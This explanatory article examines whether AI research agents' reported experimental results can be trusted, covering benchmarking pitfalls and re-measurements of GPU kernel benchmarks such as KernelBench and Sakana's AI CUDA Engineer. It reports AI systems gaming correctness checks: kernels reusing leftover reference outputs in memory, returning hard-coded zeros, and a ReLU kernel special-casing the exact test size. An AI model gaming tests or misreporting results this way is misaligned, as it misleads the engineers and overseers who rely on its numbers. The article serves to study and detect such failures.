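# Can AI research agents be trusted to run and report experiments?

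## How a sound-looking experiment yields a wrong number

An AI research agent is a language model with tools that plans experiments, writes and runs the code, and reports the results. It can install software, start a training run and read the output when it finishes, all with little human help. Engineers use these agents to speed up programs and tune machine-learning models, and some researchers give them whole projects, from the question to the written paper. The agent usually reports a number, such as a 5% speedup in a program or a two-point gain in a model's score. Whether to believe that number is largely a question about measurement that predates AI.

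An experiment follows much the same steps from question to report whatever the subject. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up a routine that reads log files. The agent reads the existing code and chooses a baseline, the existing method or program it will compare a new one against. It writes a harness, the code that runs an experiment, times or scores it, and records the outcome. Then it writes a variant of the routine, runs both versions through the harness, compares the times, changes something and tries again, perhaps dozens of times in an afternoon. Finally, it reports a speed-up of 1.05×, meaning the baseline's running time divided by the new running time is 1.05. It also leaves artifacts (the code, logs, configuration and result files), which the engineer may or may not open.

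That figure can be wrong in three ways. The harness may mismeasure it, so that the recorded time does not reflect the routine's speed. The agent may select it from many attempts, showing the engineer only the luckiest of fifty. Or the report may not match the runs, giving 1.05× where the log has 1.01×, or describing ten runs where there was one.

A report that doesn't match what the code did or produced counts as fabrication, whether or not anyone intended it. Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting the harness instead of doing the task, for example with a routine that recognises the test file and returns a stored answer. The best-known case is the GPU speed-ups that the company Sakana AI announced in early 2025 and then had to correct. When a score has been hacked, the report can still match the log. In an honest error, the code does the task and the report matches the log,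 but the number is still wrong. A reader can catch fabrication by comparing the report with the log, and can often catch reward hacking by reading the code closely. Honest errors tend to pass both checks because nothing in the code or the log looks wrong.

Well before there were AI agents, computer scientists who time programs and compare search engines worked out how a sound-looking experiment yields a wrong number. Four causes recur in their papers: a machine whose setup favours one side, a system already warmed up, an outdated baseline, and a test run only once.

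### Environment-dependent bias

How fast a program runs depends partly on where its code and data sit in memory. Processors fetch memory in fixed blocks and use addresses to predict what comes next, so a short loop that fits inside one block can run faster than the same loop spread over two. The link order and the size of the process environment determine these addresses without anyone choosing them. The link order is the order in which the build process joins the compiled files into one program. The process environment is the list of settings, such as the user name and search paths, that a Unix-like system passes to every program it starts. The system places that list in memory ahead of the program's stack, which holds local variables, so a longer list pushes the stack to different addresses.

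In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) tested whether programs run faster when the compiler gcc applies its O3 level of optimisation rather than the milder O2. They ran twelve C programs from a standard suite, SPEC CPU2006, with the usual precautions. They used nearly idle machines, local disks and a minimal environment, and repeated every run several times. Then they changed only the link order, or only the environment size. Over 33 link orders, the speed-up from O3 on a program named perlbench ranged from 0.92, a slowdown, to 1.10. On another program, lbm, lengthening an environment variable that the program never uses changed the result from a 12% slowdown to a 9% gain. Five runs per setting gave tight confidence intervals, so each result looked solid in its own setup. Because a longer user name also enlarges the environment,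 a colleague running the same experiment could have got an equally solid result with the opposite sign.

This is environment-dependent bias, a systematic error caused by the machine or its setup, which repeating the run in the same setup does not remove. The figures for perlbench and lbm are extremes. The median gap between a program's best and worst link order was 2% on the newer of the two machines and 8% on the older one, and the gaps for environment size were about half as large. But the gains reported in the field were also small. Mytkowicz and colleagues looked at 88 papers with experimental sections from four leading conferences and found a median reported speed-up of 10%. None of the papers dealt adequately with the bias. Averaging over many programs did not remove it either, since the mean speed-up across all twelve programs still varied by 7% over 66 setups.

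They dealt with this by randomising the setup. For perlbench they combined 22 link orders with 22 environment sizes, ran the program in all 484 combinations, and estimated the speed-up from O3 at 1.007 ± 0.003. So the true benefit was under 1%, whereas a single setup could have shown anything from an 8% loss to a 10% gain. A later tool, *Stabilizer*, keeps reshuffling the positions of functions, stack and heap while the program runs. Its developers found that the difference between O3 and O2 across the whole SPEC suite was indistinguishable from noise, which is compatible with a tiny real gain on one program. But randomising only covers the factors that somebody thought to vary, so it can miss others such as room temperature, which affects a processor's clock speed.

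An agent's small edits to code shift the position in memory of everything that comes after them, so a variant with no merit can be faster every time it runs on the agent's machine.

### Warm state

Warm state means caches, compiled code, memory or files left by earlier runs that change what a later run measures. For example, an operating system keeps recently read files in memory, so the first program to read a large file has to wait for the disk, while the next can read it from memory. A harness that always times the baseline before the variant therefore makes the variant look faster than it is.

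Timing Java programs can go wrong in a subtler way. The Java virtual machine first runs a program slowly while it identifies the loops and methods that run most often, then compiles those into fast machine code as the program continues. This is called just-in-time compilation. To measure the program's long-term speed, developers have to discard the timings from this warm-up period, and the standard Java benchmarking tool requires them to specify in advance how long it will last.

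In *Towards effective assessment of steady state performance in Java software*, Traini, Cortellessa and colleagues (2022) tested how accurate those guesses were. They ran 586 benchmarks from 30 open-source projects, each in ten fresh virtual machines, which took about 93 days of computing. To find the point where each run settled, they used a statistical method that detects shifts in a series of timings. About 11% of the runs never settled, and 43.5% of the benchmarks had at least one such run. The developers' warm-up setting was right to within five seconds in 19% of runs. It was too long in 48%, which only wastes time, and too short in 32%.

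Stopping the warm-up too early seems to be a greater danger than timing a run that never settles. Once the early timings were discarded, runs that never settled differed from settled runs of the same benchmark by a median of only 2%. Where the developers' warm-up was too short, the measured times were off by a median of 7% and a mean of 17%, and in nine projects by at least 20%. An agent writing a harness for an unfamiliar program has less to go on than these developers, who knew the code they were timing. A warm-up that is long enough for the baseline may also end before the new version is fully compiled, or the reverse.

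### Stale baselines

A measurement that avoids both problems can still mislead if the baseline is stale, meaning older, slower or less well tuned than what people use now. The gain over a stale baseline is real, but it may not carry over to a good system, which has often removed the same inefficiency by other means.

The classic evidence comes from information retrieval, the study of search engines, where researchers have long tested ideas on shared collections of documents and queries from a series of evaluations called TREC. *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, 2009) tabulated the scores in 108 papers from two main conferences between 1998 and 2008. Many of the papers reported a statistically significant improvement over their baseline, yet scores on the standard document-search tasks showed no upward trend over the decade. Many of the "improved" results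 in 2008 fell below the median TREC entry of ten years before. On one collection, a free search engine, Terrier, beat all but four of the results published since its release in 2005. Results on a separate web-search task did improve.

The same group's fuller paper that year, *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, tested what happens when common search techniques are combined in one system. According to Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, the gains added up on average but not in every case, and the benefit of one technique depended on which others were already in use. They also argue that search made some progress in the years the survey covered, contrary to a popular reading of it. Many of the survey's charts compared short-query experiments with record scores from much longer queries. Among short-query experiments alone, published results beat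 the best TREC score more than once on every collection that Kharazmi and colleagues re-plotted.

That makes the history look better but doesn't change the practical lesson. In their own experiments on newer techniques, Kharazmi and colleagues found that a significant gain over a weak baseline was a poor predictor of a gain over a strong one, and that some techniques made strong systems worse. Testing against several weak baselines instead of one did not help much. An agent told to beat "the existing code" uses whatever baseline is in the folder, even a weak one.

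### Missing repetitions

Without several repetitions, or fresh runs of the same experiment, nobody can tell whether a difference in results comes from the programs being compared or from variation between runs. According to *Statistically Rigorous Java Performance Evaluation* (Georges, Buytaert and Eeckhout, 2007), Java running times vary because the virtual machine samples the program to decide what to compile, threads take turns in a different order, and garbage collection, the automatic clearing of unused memory, starts at different moments. Georges and colleagues also reviewed 50 papers on Java performance and found that only four gave confidence intervals. Sixteen did not describe their method at all, and the most common way to summarize many runs as one number was to report the best run.

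To measure how often the usual shortcuts mislead, they compared five garbage collectors at 21 memory sizes on a range of programs, once with the shortcuts and once with confidence intervals from 30 runs. In one comparison, the best of 30 runs put the SemiSpace collector clearly ahead of GenCopy, but only because SemiSpace had one very good run among many ordinary ones. On average the two were about level. In up to 16% of the start-up time comparisons, the shortcuts showed a winner when the difference might be due to chance, and some shortcuts gave the wrong winner in more than 3%. Adding runs made means and medians more reliable, but not the best run.

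Rented machines add variation because customers share the hardware. In *Software Microbenchmarking in the Cloud. How Bad is it Really?*, Laaber, Scheuner and Leitner (2019) ran 19 small benchmarks on three commercial clouds and one dedicated server. The standard deviation ranged from 0.03% to more than 100% of the mean, depending on the benchmark and machine. They also compared code with itself, so any reported change was a false alarm. For one benchmark from a text-search library, comparing a single run on one cloud machine with a single run on another gave a false alarm 71% to 92% of the time, depending on the type of machine.

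Each of those runs held dozens of timings that agreed closely, so the statistical test understated the uncertainty. For this purpose, a loop that times a function a thousand times within one run counts as one repetition. When both sides' runs came from the same three machines, with five runs per side on each, false alarms fell to 1% or less on every cloud machine type.

Some benchmarks for AI-written code supply an ordinary solution and a supposedly faster one for each task. Two popular ones, EffiBench and Mercury, time each program only once. Le, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, ran both solutions 30 times each on 1,538 tasks from four such benchmarks and found that only 6.11% of the "faster" solutions were significantly faster. One of the others only reordered some conditional statements. But when they read 308 of the cases with no clear difference,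 they found that 209 contained changes that should have made the code faster. The test inputs were too small to show the improvement, and more runs wouldn't fix that because they only reduce noise.

### Fifty useless variants

Noise does the most harm when someone can choose among noisy results. Suppose the log-reading routine's running time is normally distributed from run to run, with a standard deviation of 2%, and the agent knows the baseline's average time well. The agent writes 50 variants, none of which changes the average running time, times each of them once and reports the fastest.

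On average, the largest of 50 draws from a standard normal distribution lies about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant will look about 2% × 2.25 = 4.5% faster than the baseline. In nine out of ten such searches, the winner's apparent gain lies between roughly 3% and 6%. Trying many variants and reporting the one that scored best inflates the result, which is called a selection effect. All 50 timings are accurate, and the effect requires neither a faulty harness nor a false statement.

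Suppose the winner and the baseline are each run ten more times. The standard error of the difference between their averages is 2% × √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 0.9%, so a real gain of 4.5% would be about five standard errors above zero. Since the variant has no effect, the new difference will fall within about 1.8% of zero 95% of the time, and the apparent gain disappears. (Ten is a round figure; the number of runs needed depends on the size of the gain.) The new average has to exclude the run that won the search, because including it as an eleventh run would add about 0.4% of false gain.

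By the same calculation, a person who tries five variants in a week can expect a false gain of about 2.3%, and an agent that tries a thousand overnight can expect one of 6.5%. The false gain grows slowly with the number of trials, but real improvements get lost more quickly. If one of the 50 variants were truly 2% faster, it would rank first in only about one search in eight. In the rest, the agent would discard it in favour of a variant that is no faster. Testing each variant for significance does not solve this by itself, because with a false-alarm rate of 5% per test, at least one of 50 useless variants will pass in 92% of searches.

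Agents also tend to work in rounds, using the winner of one search as the starting point for the next. If the harness times the starting point again in each round and the report multiplies the gains together, five rounds of 50 useless variants each produce a reported speedup of 25%, even though the program is no faster. Running the first and last versions again and comparing them directly would reveal the error. The engineer has no reason to ask for that comparison unless the report includes the number of variants the agent tried.

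However, ten fresh runs will not correct for a speedup that comes from a lucky memory layout. If the winning edit happened to move a frequently executed loop to a better position in memory, the variant will stay faster in all ten runs on that machine, but perhaps not on others.

Run-to-run noise of a few per cent cannot explain a very large gain. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a change that the coding agent Devin proposed to the scheduling software cal.com, with a claim that it cut one function's running time from six seconds to about 70 milliseconds. A maintainer accepted the change 1.1 hours later, and nobody reported repeating the measurement. The doubts about a claimed 85-fold speed-up concern the harness, the choice of workload and the baseline.

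### The same pitfalls in machine learning

Machine learning experiments more often measure a score than a running time, but the same four pitfalls apply. Repeating an experiment usually means training the model again with a new random seed, the number that determines its starting weights and the order in which it sees the data. If scores vary by half a percentage point from seed to seed, the best of 50 worthless changes to the training recipe will look about 1.1 points better than the original. The choice of test questions adds a separate source of error. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of about 1.3 points from this source alone. Running more seeds doesn't reduce this error, because every run uses the same questions. An agent that picks the variant with the best test score is therefore partly picking the one that suits those particular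 questions.

Hardware can bias an experiment, much as link order can bias measurements of compiled programs. Different graphics processors or library versions may add long lists of numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding, usually with only a slight effect. A larger bias arises when one method fits in the memory of the agent's machine and the baseline does not, so the baseline has to run with smaller batches of examples or at lower numerical precision. Repeating the comparison on the same machine does not reveal this bias, because the same memory limit applies each time.

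Files left by one run can distort the results of the next. If the first run leaves a preprocessed dataset on disk, the second skips that step and looks quicker to train. Worse, a training script may silently resume from a saved model in its output folder, so the "new" method gets twice the training of the old one. An agent that launches many runs in one working directory creates many opportunities for these errors.

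The agent's equivalent of a stale baseline is an undertuned one. An agent may spend forty runs adjusting the learning rate of its own method and then run the baseline once on default settings. Human researchers have produced the same imbalance. Ten years after the survey of search papers, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, collected 109 papers that reported results on a single TREC collection. In 60% of them, including 12 of the 18 on neural networks, the best result was worse than that of untuned RM3, a standard query-expansion method. When Yang and colleagues added five neural models to a well-tuned version of RM3, one of the five improved on it significantly. The neural approach therefore had some value, but a good deal less than the individual papers had suggested. They tested only one toolkit's versions of the models, trained on little data,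 so we don't know how the other four would do with more.

### Running it again and measuring it again

Someone who doubts an agent's number can check it in two ways. Re-execution means running the agent's own code again to see whether it gives the reported number. Re-measurement means testing the claim again with a corrected harness, baseline or machine. People who speak of reproducing a result often mean re-execution, which takes less work because the artifacts already contain everything needed.

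Re-execution is good at exposing numbers that never came from the code and numbers that came from one lucky run, but it repeats systematic errors. Had someone re-executed the lbm comparison in an environment of the original size, they would have got the same slowdown, with the same tight interval, and become more confident in a result that a few hundred bytes of unused text can reverse. A stale baseline would also go undetected, because the rerun would use the same one. In machine learning, even a lucky result can be repeatable. If the agent's script fixes the random seed that won the search, running the script again may return exactly the winning score.

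| Source of the wrong number | What re-execution gives | What re-measurement has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | A different number from the report's | Nothing, if the code itself is sound |
| Selection from many runs | A smaller gain, unless the script fixes the winning seed | New seeds, and new test data where the test set guided the choice |
| Environment-dependent bias | The same biased number, if the setup is the same | The machine, link order and environment size, preferably at random |
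| Warm state | Often the same number; a different one if the checker starts from a clean system | The order of the runs, the starting state, the length of the warm-up |
| Stale baseline | The same number | The baseline, with equal tuning for both sides |
| Reward hacking | The same inflated score | The harness |

Re-measurement is harder for the checker, because each choice of machine, workload or baseline is open to argument. When the new number disagrees with the old one, the agent's claim may be wrong, or the checker may have measured something different. Mytkowicz and colleagues suggest settling such cases by changing only the suspected cause and seeing whether the effect goes away. They suspected that environment size altered the O3 comparison by moving the stack. They forced the stack to start at the same address whatever the environment size, and the speed-up stopped varying with environment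 size for every program except perlbench. Perlbench copies its environment into the heap, another region of memory, when it starts. When they fixed the heap's starting address and let the stack move, environment size had a much smaller effect on perlbench's speed-up, and they attributed the remaining effect to the stack.

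## Reported GPU speed-ups measured again

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, where thousands of threads apply the same operation to different parts of the data. A neural network runs as a long series of kernels, such as one that multiplies two matrices and another that replaces negative numbers with zero. Most researchers never write kernels. They describe their models in PyTorch, a Python library that calls kernels engineers at Nvidia and elsewhere have already tuned. People who need more speed write their own, usually in CUDA, Nvidia's programming language.

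A claim that a new GPU kernel is faster seems easy to verify. A harness runs the kernel and the original PyTorch code on the same random inputs, checks that their outputs agree within a small tolerance, and times both. No one has to judge the results, so an agent can try hundreds of kernels overnight. KernelBench, which Stanford researchers released in early 2025, became the standard test. Its 250 tasks cover 100 single operations (level 1), 100 short chains of operations (level 2) and 50 whole networks (level 3).

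### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an agent called the AI CUDA Engineer, which it said could write kernels that ran 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's for common operations. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked. Language models first translated the PyTorch code into a working kernel. The system then improved that kernel in rounds. In each round it showed the models up to five of the correct kernels found so far, ordered from slowest to fastest, asked for four new ones, and tested them.

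The typical gain in the report was much smaller than the one in the announcement. Across all 250 KernelBench tasks, the median speed-up over PyTorch was 1.34×. The report's abstract gives 1.52×, the median for the 186 tasks where the best kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch. Gains of 50× or more came from particular operations, such as multiplying by a diagonal matrix.

Programmers outside Sakana soon tested the kernels it had published. They found that one kernel, which Sakana had listed as 150 times faster than PyTorch, was about three times slower. It also passed the correctness check only if PyTorch's version had run before it.

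The cause was warm state, which here made a wrong program look correct instead of only making a correct one look faster. When PyTorch's version ran, it left the right answer in the GPU's memory. PyTorch reuses freed blocks of memory, so the new kernel could be given the block that still held the answer for its own output. A kernel that wrote little or nothing would then pass the check, and it would be very fast because it did almost no work.

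Sakana apologised. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) quotes a company statement saying that the memory exploit had let the system avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases", and that the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. An amended version of the report changes this wording to "a small percentage of cases" and credits a Twitter user, main_horse, with helping to find the problem. Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that preliminary results put the real gain closer to 10–100%, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

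Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published a fuller correction that September in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a revised system with newer models on the 200 tasks in KernelBench's first two levels and measured an average speed-up of 3.13×. When they removed the more than 80 tasks they considered contaminated, the average fell to 1.49×. Sakana AI has since put the revised paper's abstract on its announcement page.

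The figure of 1.49× is an average over fewer tasks, so it doesn't mean that every kernel's speed-up was half what it seemed. Some of the excluded kernels also return correct outputs, including two "cheating" kernels whose code is printed in the revised paper. One multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix and scored 51× against a weak baseline. It scales each row by one number, while the PyTorch reference builds the full diagonal matrix, zeros included, and does a complete multiplication. The speed-up is real, but a PyTorch user could get most of it by rewriting one line. The other kernel scored 124× on a faulty task. The task is a chain of operations that includes softmax, a function that rescales a list of numbers to add up to 1, and applies it to lists of one number each. The result of that step is always 1 whatever the input, and the kernel has that 1 written into it.

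### Other ways to pass the check

*KernelBench v0.1*, a later post by Scaling Intelligence Lab about a revised version of the benchmark, describes the invalid kernels that the benchmark's developers see most often. Some submissions contain no new kernel and only call PyTorch's or Nvidia's library functions. Others include a kernel that the program never runs. Some compute nothing and reuse the reference's output left in memory, as happened at Sakana. Others make the recorded time too short. A GPU processes work in queues called streams while the main program continues, so if a kernel runs in one stream and the timer measures another, the recorded time leaves out the kernel's work.

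The developers recommend comparing any reported time with the shortest time the hardware physically allows. Multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100 processor can do at most about 990 trillion a second in the 16-bit format BF16, so the multiplication needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Reading the inputs and writing the result needs at least 0.029 milliseconds, but that can overlap with the arithmetic, so the larger figure is the limit. If a kernel appears to finish sooner, something is wrong. The check takes little effort, but it only catches extreme cases. For example, a kernel that should take 0.3 milliseconds but skips a third of the work would pass, because it would still take about 0.2 milliseconds.

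The revision also repaired many of the tasks. Dozens had been so small that launching the kernel took longer than running it, which hid differences between good and bad code. The developers enlarged the inputs until most tasks took between 1 and 15 milliseconds. The task of replacing negative numbers with zero, for example, went from 0.013 milliseconds to 6.97. Some recurrent networks had kept their internal state from one call to the next, another case of warm state. The new version passes that state in explicitly. The developers also added an option to test kernels on a wider mix of random inputs, but left it off by default.

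### KernelBench-Verified

In July 2026 researchers at Meta and Stanford published a more thorough re-measurement, *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026). They gave the KernelBench problems to seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote five kernels per problem, and the fastest correct one counted. The researchers dropped three of the 250 problems because the correct output is always zero. GPT-5.5 had recognised this on all three, returned zeros, and scored speed-ups of 34×, 71× and 235×.

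They then changed two things about the scoring, starting with the baseline. Recent Nvidia processors contain Tensor Cores, special units that multiply small blocks of numbers at once. Multiplications of ordinary 32-bit numbers can run on these units in a mode called TF32, which rounds the inputs from 23 fraction bits to 10 and can make large multiplications up to eight times faster. One line of PyTorch enables TF32, but KernelBench's baseline didn't use it. A submission that only called Nvidia's own library with TF32 enabled could therefore show a large speed-up that any user could have got by adding that line.

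Zhang and colleagues also made the correctness check stricter. KernelBench draws many of its test inputs uniformly between 0 and 1. They tested each kernel on those inputs, on the same inputs multiplied by 3 and by 0.01, and on the inputs with their signs reversed. A kernel that failed any of the four tests counted as incorrect. They kept the input dimensions fixed because writing a kernel for particular dimensions is normal practice and often what makes it fast.

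With both changes, GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43× to 0.88×. The average is a geometric mean, in which a 2× speed-up and a 2× slowdown cancel out. At 0.88×, the model's kernels took about 14% longer than PyTorch. The other six models scored between 0.47× and 0.80×.

Even when the average speed-up is below 1×, many of the kernels can be useful. GPT-5.5 beat the new baseline on 53% of the problems. Its kernel for GELU, a common function, was 8.5 times faster and passed all four tests. PyTorch ran GELU as seven separate kernels, each reading its data from memory and writing it back, and GPT-5.5 combined them into one. Someone could benefit by keeping only the faster kernels, provided they can identify them correctly.

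The fastest kernel in the benchmark, written by GPT-5.5 and scored at 374×, skipped the computation it was being timed on. It was supposed to compute ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The standard test inputs contain no negative numbers, so returning them unchanged gives the right answer. The kernel did this whenever the input had exactly 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, the size used in the test, and ran a real ReLU kernel for any other size. Testing it on other sizes would therefore not have exposed the shortcut, but reversing the signs of the test inputs did.

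### How much came from the baseline

Zhang and colleagues also scored the kernels with each change on its own. For GPT-5.5 on the short chains, the new baseline alone cut the speed-up from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the extra inputs then lowered it only to 0.85×. On single operations the extra inputs mattered more, lowering the speed-up from 1.37× to 1.17×, and the new baseline lowered it further to 0.90×. At both levels the new baseline reduced the speed-up more than catching false kernels did, though on single operations the two effects were fairly close. TF32 speeds up multiplications and convolutions, which dominate the chains, while the easiest functions to fake are simple ones like ReLU.

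They also counted the problems that each change affected:

| Level | New baseline only | Extra inputs only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 16 | 26 | 0 | 58 |
| Short chains | 32 | 2 | 5 | 61 |
| Whole networks | 5 | 1 | 1 | 43 |

The table counts a problem under the baseline if changing the baseline at least halved the speed-up for one or more of the seven models, and under the inputs if one or more models' kernels passed the old check but failed the new one. It therefore overstates how often any single model went wrong.

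A kernel can also fail the new inputs because of a mistake that a human programmer could easily make, rather than reward hacking. One GPT-5.5 kernel calculated a variance by subtracting the square of the mean from the mean of the squares. This formula is algebraically correct but loses accuracy when the two quantities are large and nearly equal. The kernel passed on inputs between 0 and 1 but was badly off when the inputs were three times larger.

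Some wrong kernels also passed the new tests. Zhang and colleagues had two language models read the code of the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six, and the researchers judged four of those to be real hacks. One was meant to calculate a running product along each row of a matrix, but stopped as soon as the product reached zero. Multiplying thousands of numbers below 1 soon gives a result too small for the computer to represent, so on the test data the rest of the row was always zero. There were probably more than four incorrect kernels, because another eight were flagged by only one model, and Zhang and colleagues describe these as incorrect simplifications that happened to stay within the tolerance.

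### Is the new baseline fair?

TF32 keeps about three significant decimal digits of each input, while full 32-bit precision keeps about seven. A kernel that does all its arithmetic at full precision is now compared with a less precise baseline. KernelBench's standard prompt shows models ordinary 32-bit PyTorch code, which doesn't clearly indicate that lower precision is acceptable. The new baseline therefore arguably penalises a model for following the specification.

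Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment in BF16, where PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default, so neither the model's kernels nor the PyTorch baseline could gain from a setting that the other lacked. GPT-5.5 scored 1.63× on the short chains, 1.12× on whole networks and 0.90× on single operations. They conclude that the low scores against TF32 don't reflect a basic inability to write fast kernels, and that models can beat an already well-optimised baseline.

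This shows that the model can produce real gains. It is a weaker defence of the TF32 baseline, because BF16 changes the workload as well as the precision. Tensor Cores multiply about twice as fast in BF16, so the other steps take a larger share of the time and combining them saves proportionally more. On one chain, GPT-5.5 merged the later steps and reached 0.21× the baseline's speed against TF32, but 1.70× in BF16. The model also solved fewer of the chains in BF16, 84.5% instead of 99%, and the average covers only solved problems. A direct test would score the kernels that stay at full precision separately, against a full-precision baseline.

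The right baseline depends on the user. Most people running neural networks can accept TF32, so 0.88× is the more useful number for them. For someone who needs seven digits of precision, the results with the old baseline and the new inputs are more useful, such as the 1.17× on single operations. Even that figure may be too high, because it includes any speed-up a kernel gets from using TF32 itself.

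The result also depends on the error tolerance. KernelBench's default for 32-bit numbers is one part in ten thousand. Zhang and colleagues relaxed it to one in a thousand, because adding up a million numbers in a different order can produce a larger error than the default allows, even in a correct kernel. Under the stricter rule, GPT-5.5 solves 83% of the single operations instead of 99%, and its average speed-up on them rises from 0.90× to 1.25×. The average rises only because the stricter rule excludes problems with long sums, on which the model's kernels tend to be slow. So the paper's main finding, that no model beats PyTorch on average at any level, holds for single operations only with the looser tolerance. GPT-5.5 stays below 1× on the chains and the whole networks under either tolerance.

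### Newer models and agents that test their own code

KernelBench-Verified tested models as they were in May 2026, on one type of processor, and did not test agents. Each model wrote its kernels in a single turn, without compiling them, timing them or seeing an error message. Choosing the best of five partly makes up for this, but an agent that can run its code should do better, as Zhang and colleagues also expect. They warn, however, that an agent told which hidden test it had failed could adjust its kernel to pass that test without fixing the underlying bug.

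The evidence on agents that revise their work in rounds is mixed. *KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems on 176 tasks. One was GEAK, an agent that writes, tests and revises kernels. Over its rounds of revision, the share of tasks with a correct kernel rose from 18.2% to 30.7%, while the average speed-up fell from 1.58× to 1.44×. Much of the fall came from adding newly repaired kernels to the average. In the first round of revision, these averaged 1.16×, against 1.58× for kernels that were already correct. Of the 352 revisions that Wang and colleagues examined, most repaired errors or changed little, and few were meant to increase speed. GEAK ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, and it might gain more from revision with a stronger model.

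Across all the systems, 46.6% of the correct kernels were slower than PyTorch, and the median speed-up was 1.0008×. When Wang and colleagues ran the kernels on six Nvidia GPU models, a typical kernel's speed-up was about twice as large on its best GPU as on its worst.

Sakana's revised agent did better under stricter tests. Lange and colleagues built a new benchmark with varied inputs and starting conditions, on which the agent achieved speed-ups of up to 2.5× for the calculations a network makes to produce an output, and smaller speed-ups for those used in training. Some kernels lost part of their speed advantage on input sizes that the search had not used, but those for a larger block of a network kept it.

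The selection effect also arises when agents try many kernels. *CudaForge* (2025), which describes another agent that revises its kernels in rounds, reports the fastest correct kernel among all the candidates for each task. That is reasonable if the user will run that kernel, but the winning time should come from a fresh run. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its own agents with Sakana's published kernels on 59 problems. For each problem, it uses the fastest kernel that a review does not reject for gaming or merely calling PyTorch, along with the speed-up that Sakana reported. The review removes false kernels, but it cannot replace a fresh run because any timing errors remain.

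Reported speed-ups are easier to trust when someone other than the agent's developers controls the test harness. In May 2026 a University of Washington team reported winning a contest for kernel-writing agents at MLSys, a conference on machine-learning systems. Outsiders judged the entries, but people steered the team's agent, and UW SyFI's *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (2026) describes the results as a small check on the approach.

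### From one kernel to a real workload

A verified speed-up of one kernel may make little difference to the speed of the program that uses it. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) tested GPT-5.6, a newer model than any in KernelBench-Verified, and then measured where real programs spend their time.

They used 56 of KernelBench's single operations, in BF16, and compared each kernel with the fastest of three PyTorch timings. Two of the three came from PyTorch's compiler, which merges operations automatically, so this baseline was stricter than the one in KernelBench-Verified. GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91.1% of the problems. When they timed every claimed speed-up again in a separate process, they confirmed speed-ups on 22 of the 56 problems, while three others disappeared. The median confirmed speed-up was 1.235×,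 and the largest was about 3×.

The second check mattered because KernelBench's own check can pass wrong outputs. In BF16 it accepts an absolute error of 0.01 in each number. One task applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers, so each correct output is only about 0.0000025, and an output of all zeros passes. Agarwal and colleagues found two kernels in their own results that had passed because of this tolerance. One scored 283× after writing 0.3% of its output. They investigated it only because no processor could have done the work that fast. The other split each row into 384 pieces and applied softmax to each piece separately, so its rows added up to 384 instead of 1. It scored a believable 1.741×, and they treated it as their best result for two days.

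To estimate the effect on a whole program, they multiplied an operation's share of the running time by the fraction of that time the new kernel saves. A kernel that is 1.235 times faster saves 19% of its own running time. If the operation takes up 3% of the program's running time, the total falls by about 0.6%, and if it takes up 40%, by about 7.6%.

Agarwal and colleagues profiled seven workloads and divided the running time between operations that a generated kernel might improve and those that existing libraries already handle very well. The operations that might be improved took between 8.9% of the running time, for a 70-billion-parameter language model producing text, and 58.2%, for a system that recommends products or content. Matrix multiplication and attention, which Nvidia and others have optimised heavily, took nearly all of the language model's running time. Agarwal and colleagues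 estimated the realistic gain for language models at roughly 1% of total running time.

Agarwal and colleagues wrote 12 new test problems for the recommender, and GPT-5.6 beat the baseline on five, with a median speed-up of 1.552×. Multiplying the 58.2% share by the success rate and the time saved gives a projected gain of 8.6%. This projection rests on five kernels, and nobody ran the whole recommender with them installed. Some estimates could also be too low, because Agarwal and colleagues count convolutions as already optimal, yet three of GPT-5.6's verified speed-ups were on convolutions.

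They list ten measurement errors of their own, each of which led them to a confident wrong conclusion. In one, they forgot to set the random seed before building each model, so the reference and the new kernel had different weights and three correct convolutions looked badly wrong. In another, their timing loop paused between trials, which let the processor's clock slow down and led them to withdraw a real speed-up. They found four of the ten errors by running a hand-written kernel they knew to be good through the whole process. People who re-measure an agent's claim need to test their own harness in a similar way, or they may reject a correct result.

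### Errors and intentions

Measuring a kernel again shows how large the error was, but not whether the model meant to mislead anyone. Zhang and colleagues call the ReLU kernel deliberate reward hacking, because its size check matches the test exactly and it includes a working kernel for every other size. A careless model could also have written it. The prompt contained the code that generates the test inputs, so the model could see their size and that none was negative. Returning those inputs unchanged is correct, but the kernel checks only the size, so it would give a wrong answer for inputs of the same size that contain negative numbers.

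When Zhang and colleagues removed the test inputs from the prompt and asked for new kernels, the four hacks they had confirmed among the surviving kernels did not recur. This suggests that the models had been using the test information in the prompt, but it does not explain why.

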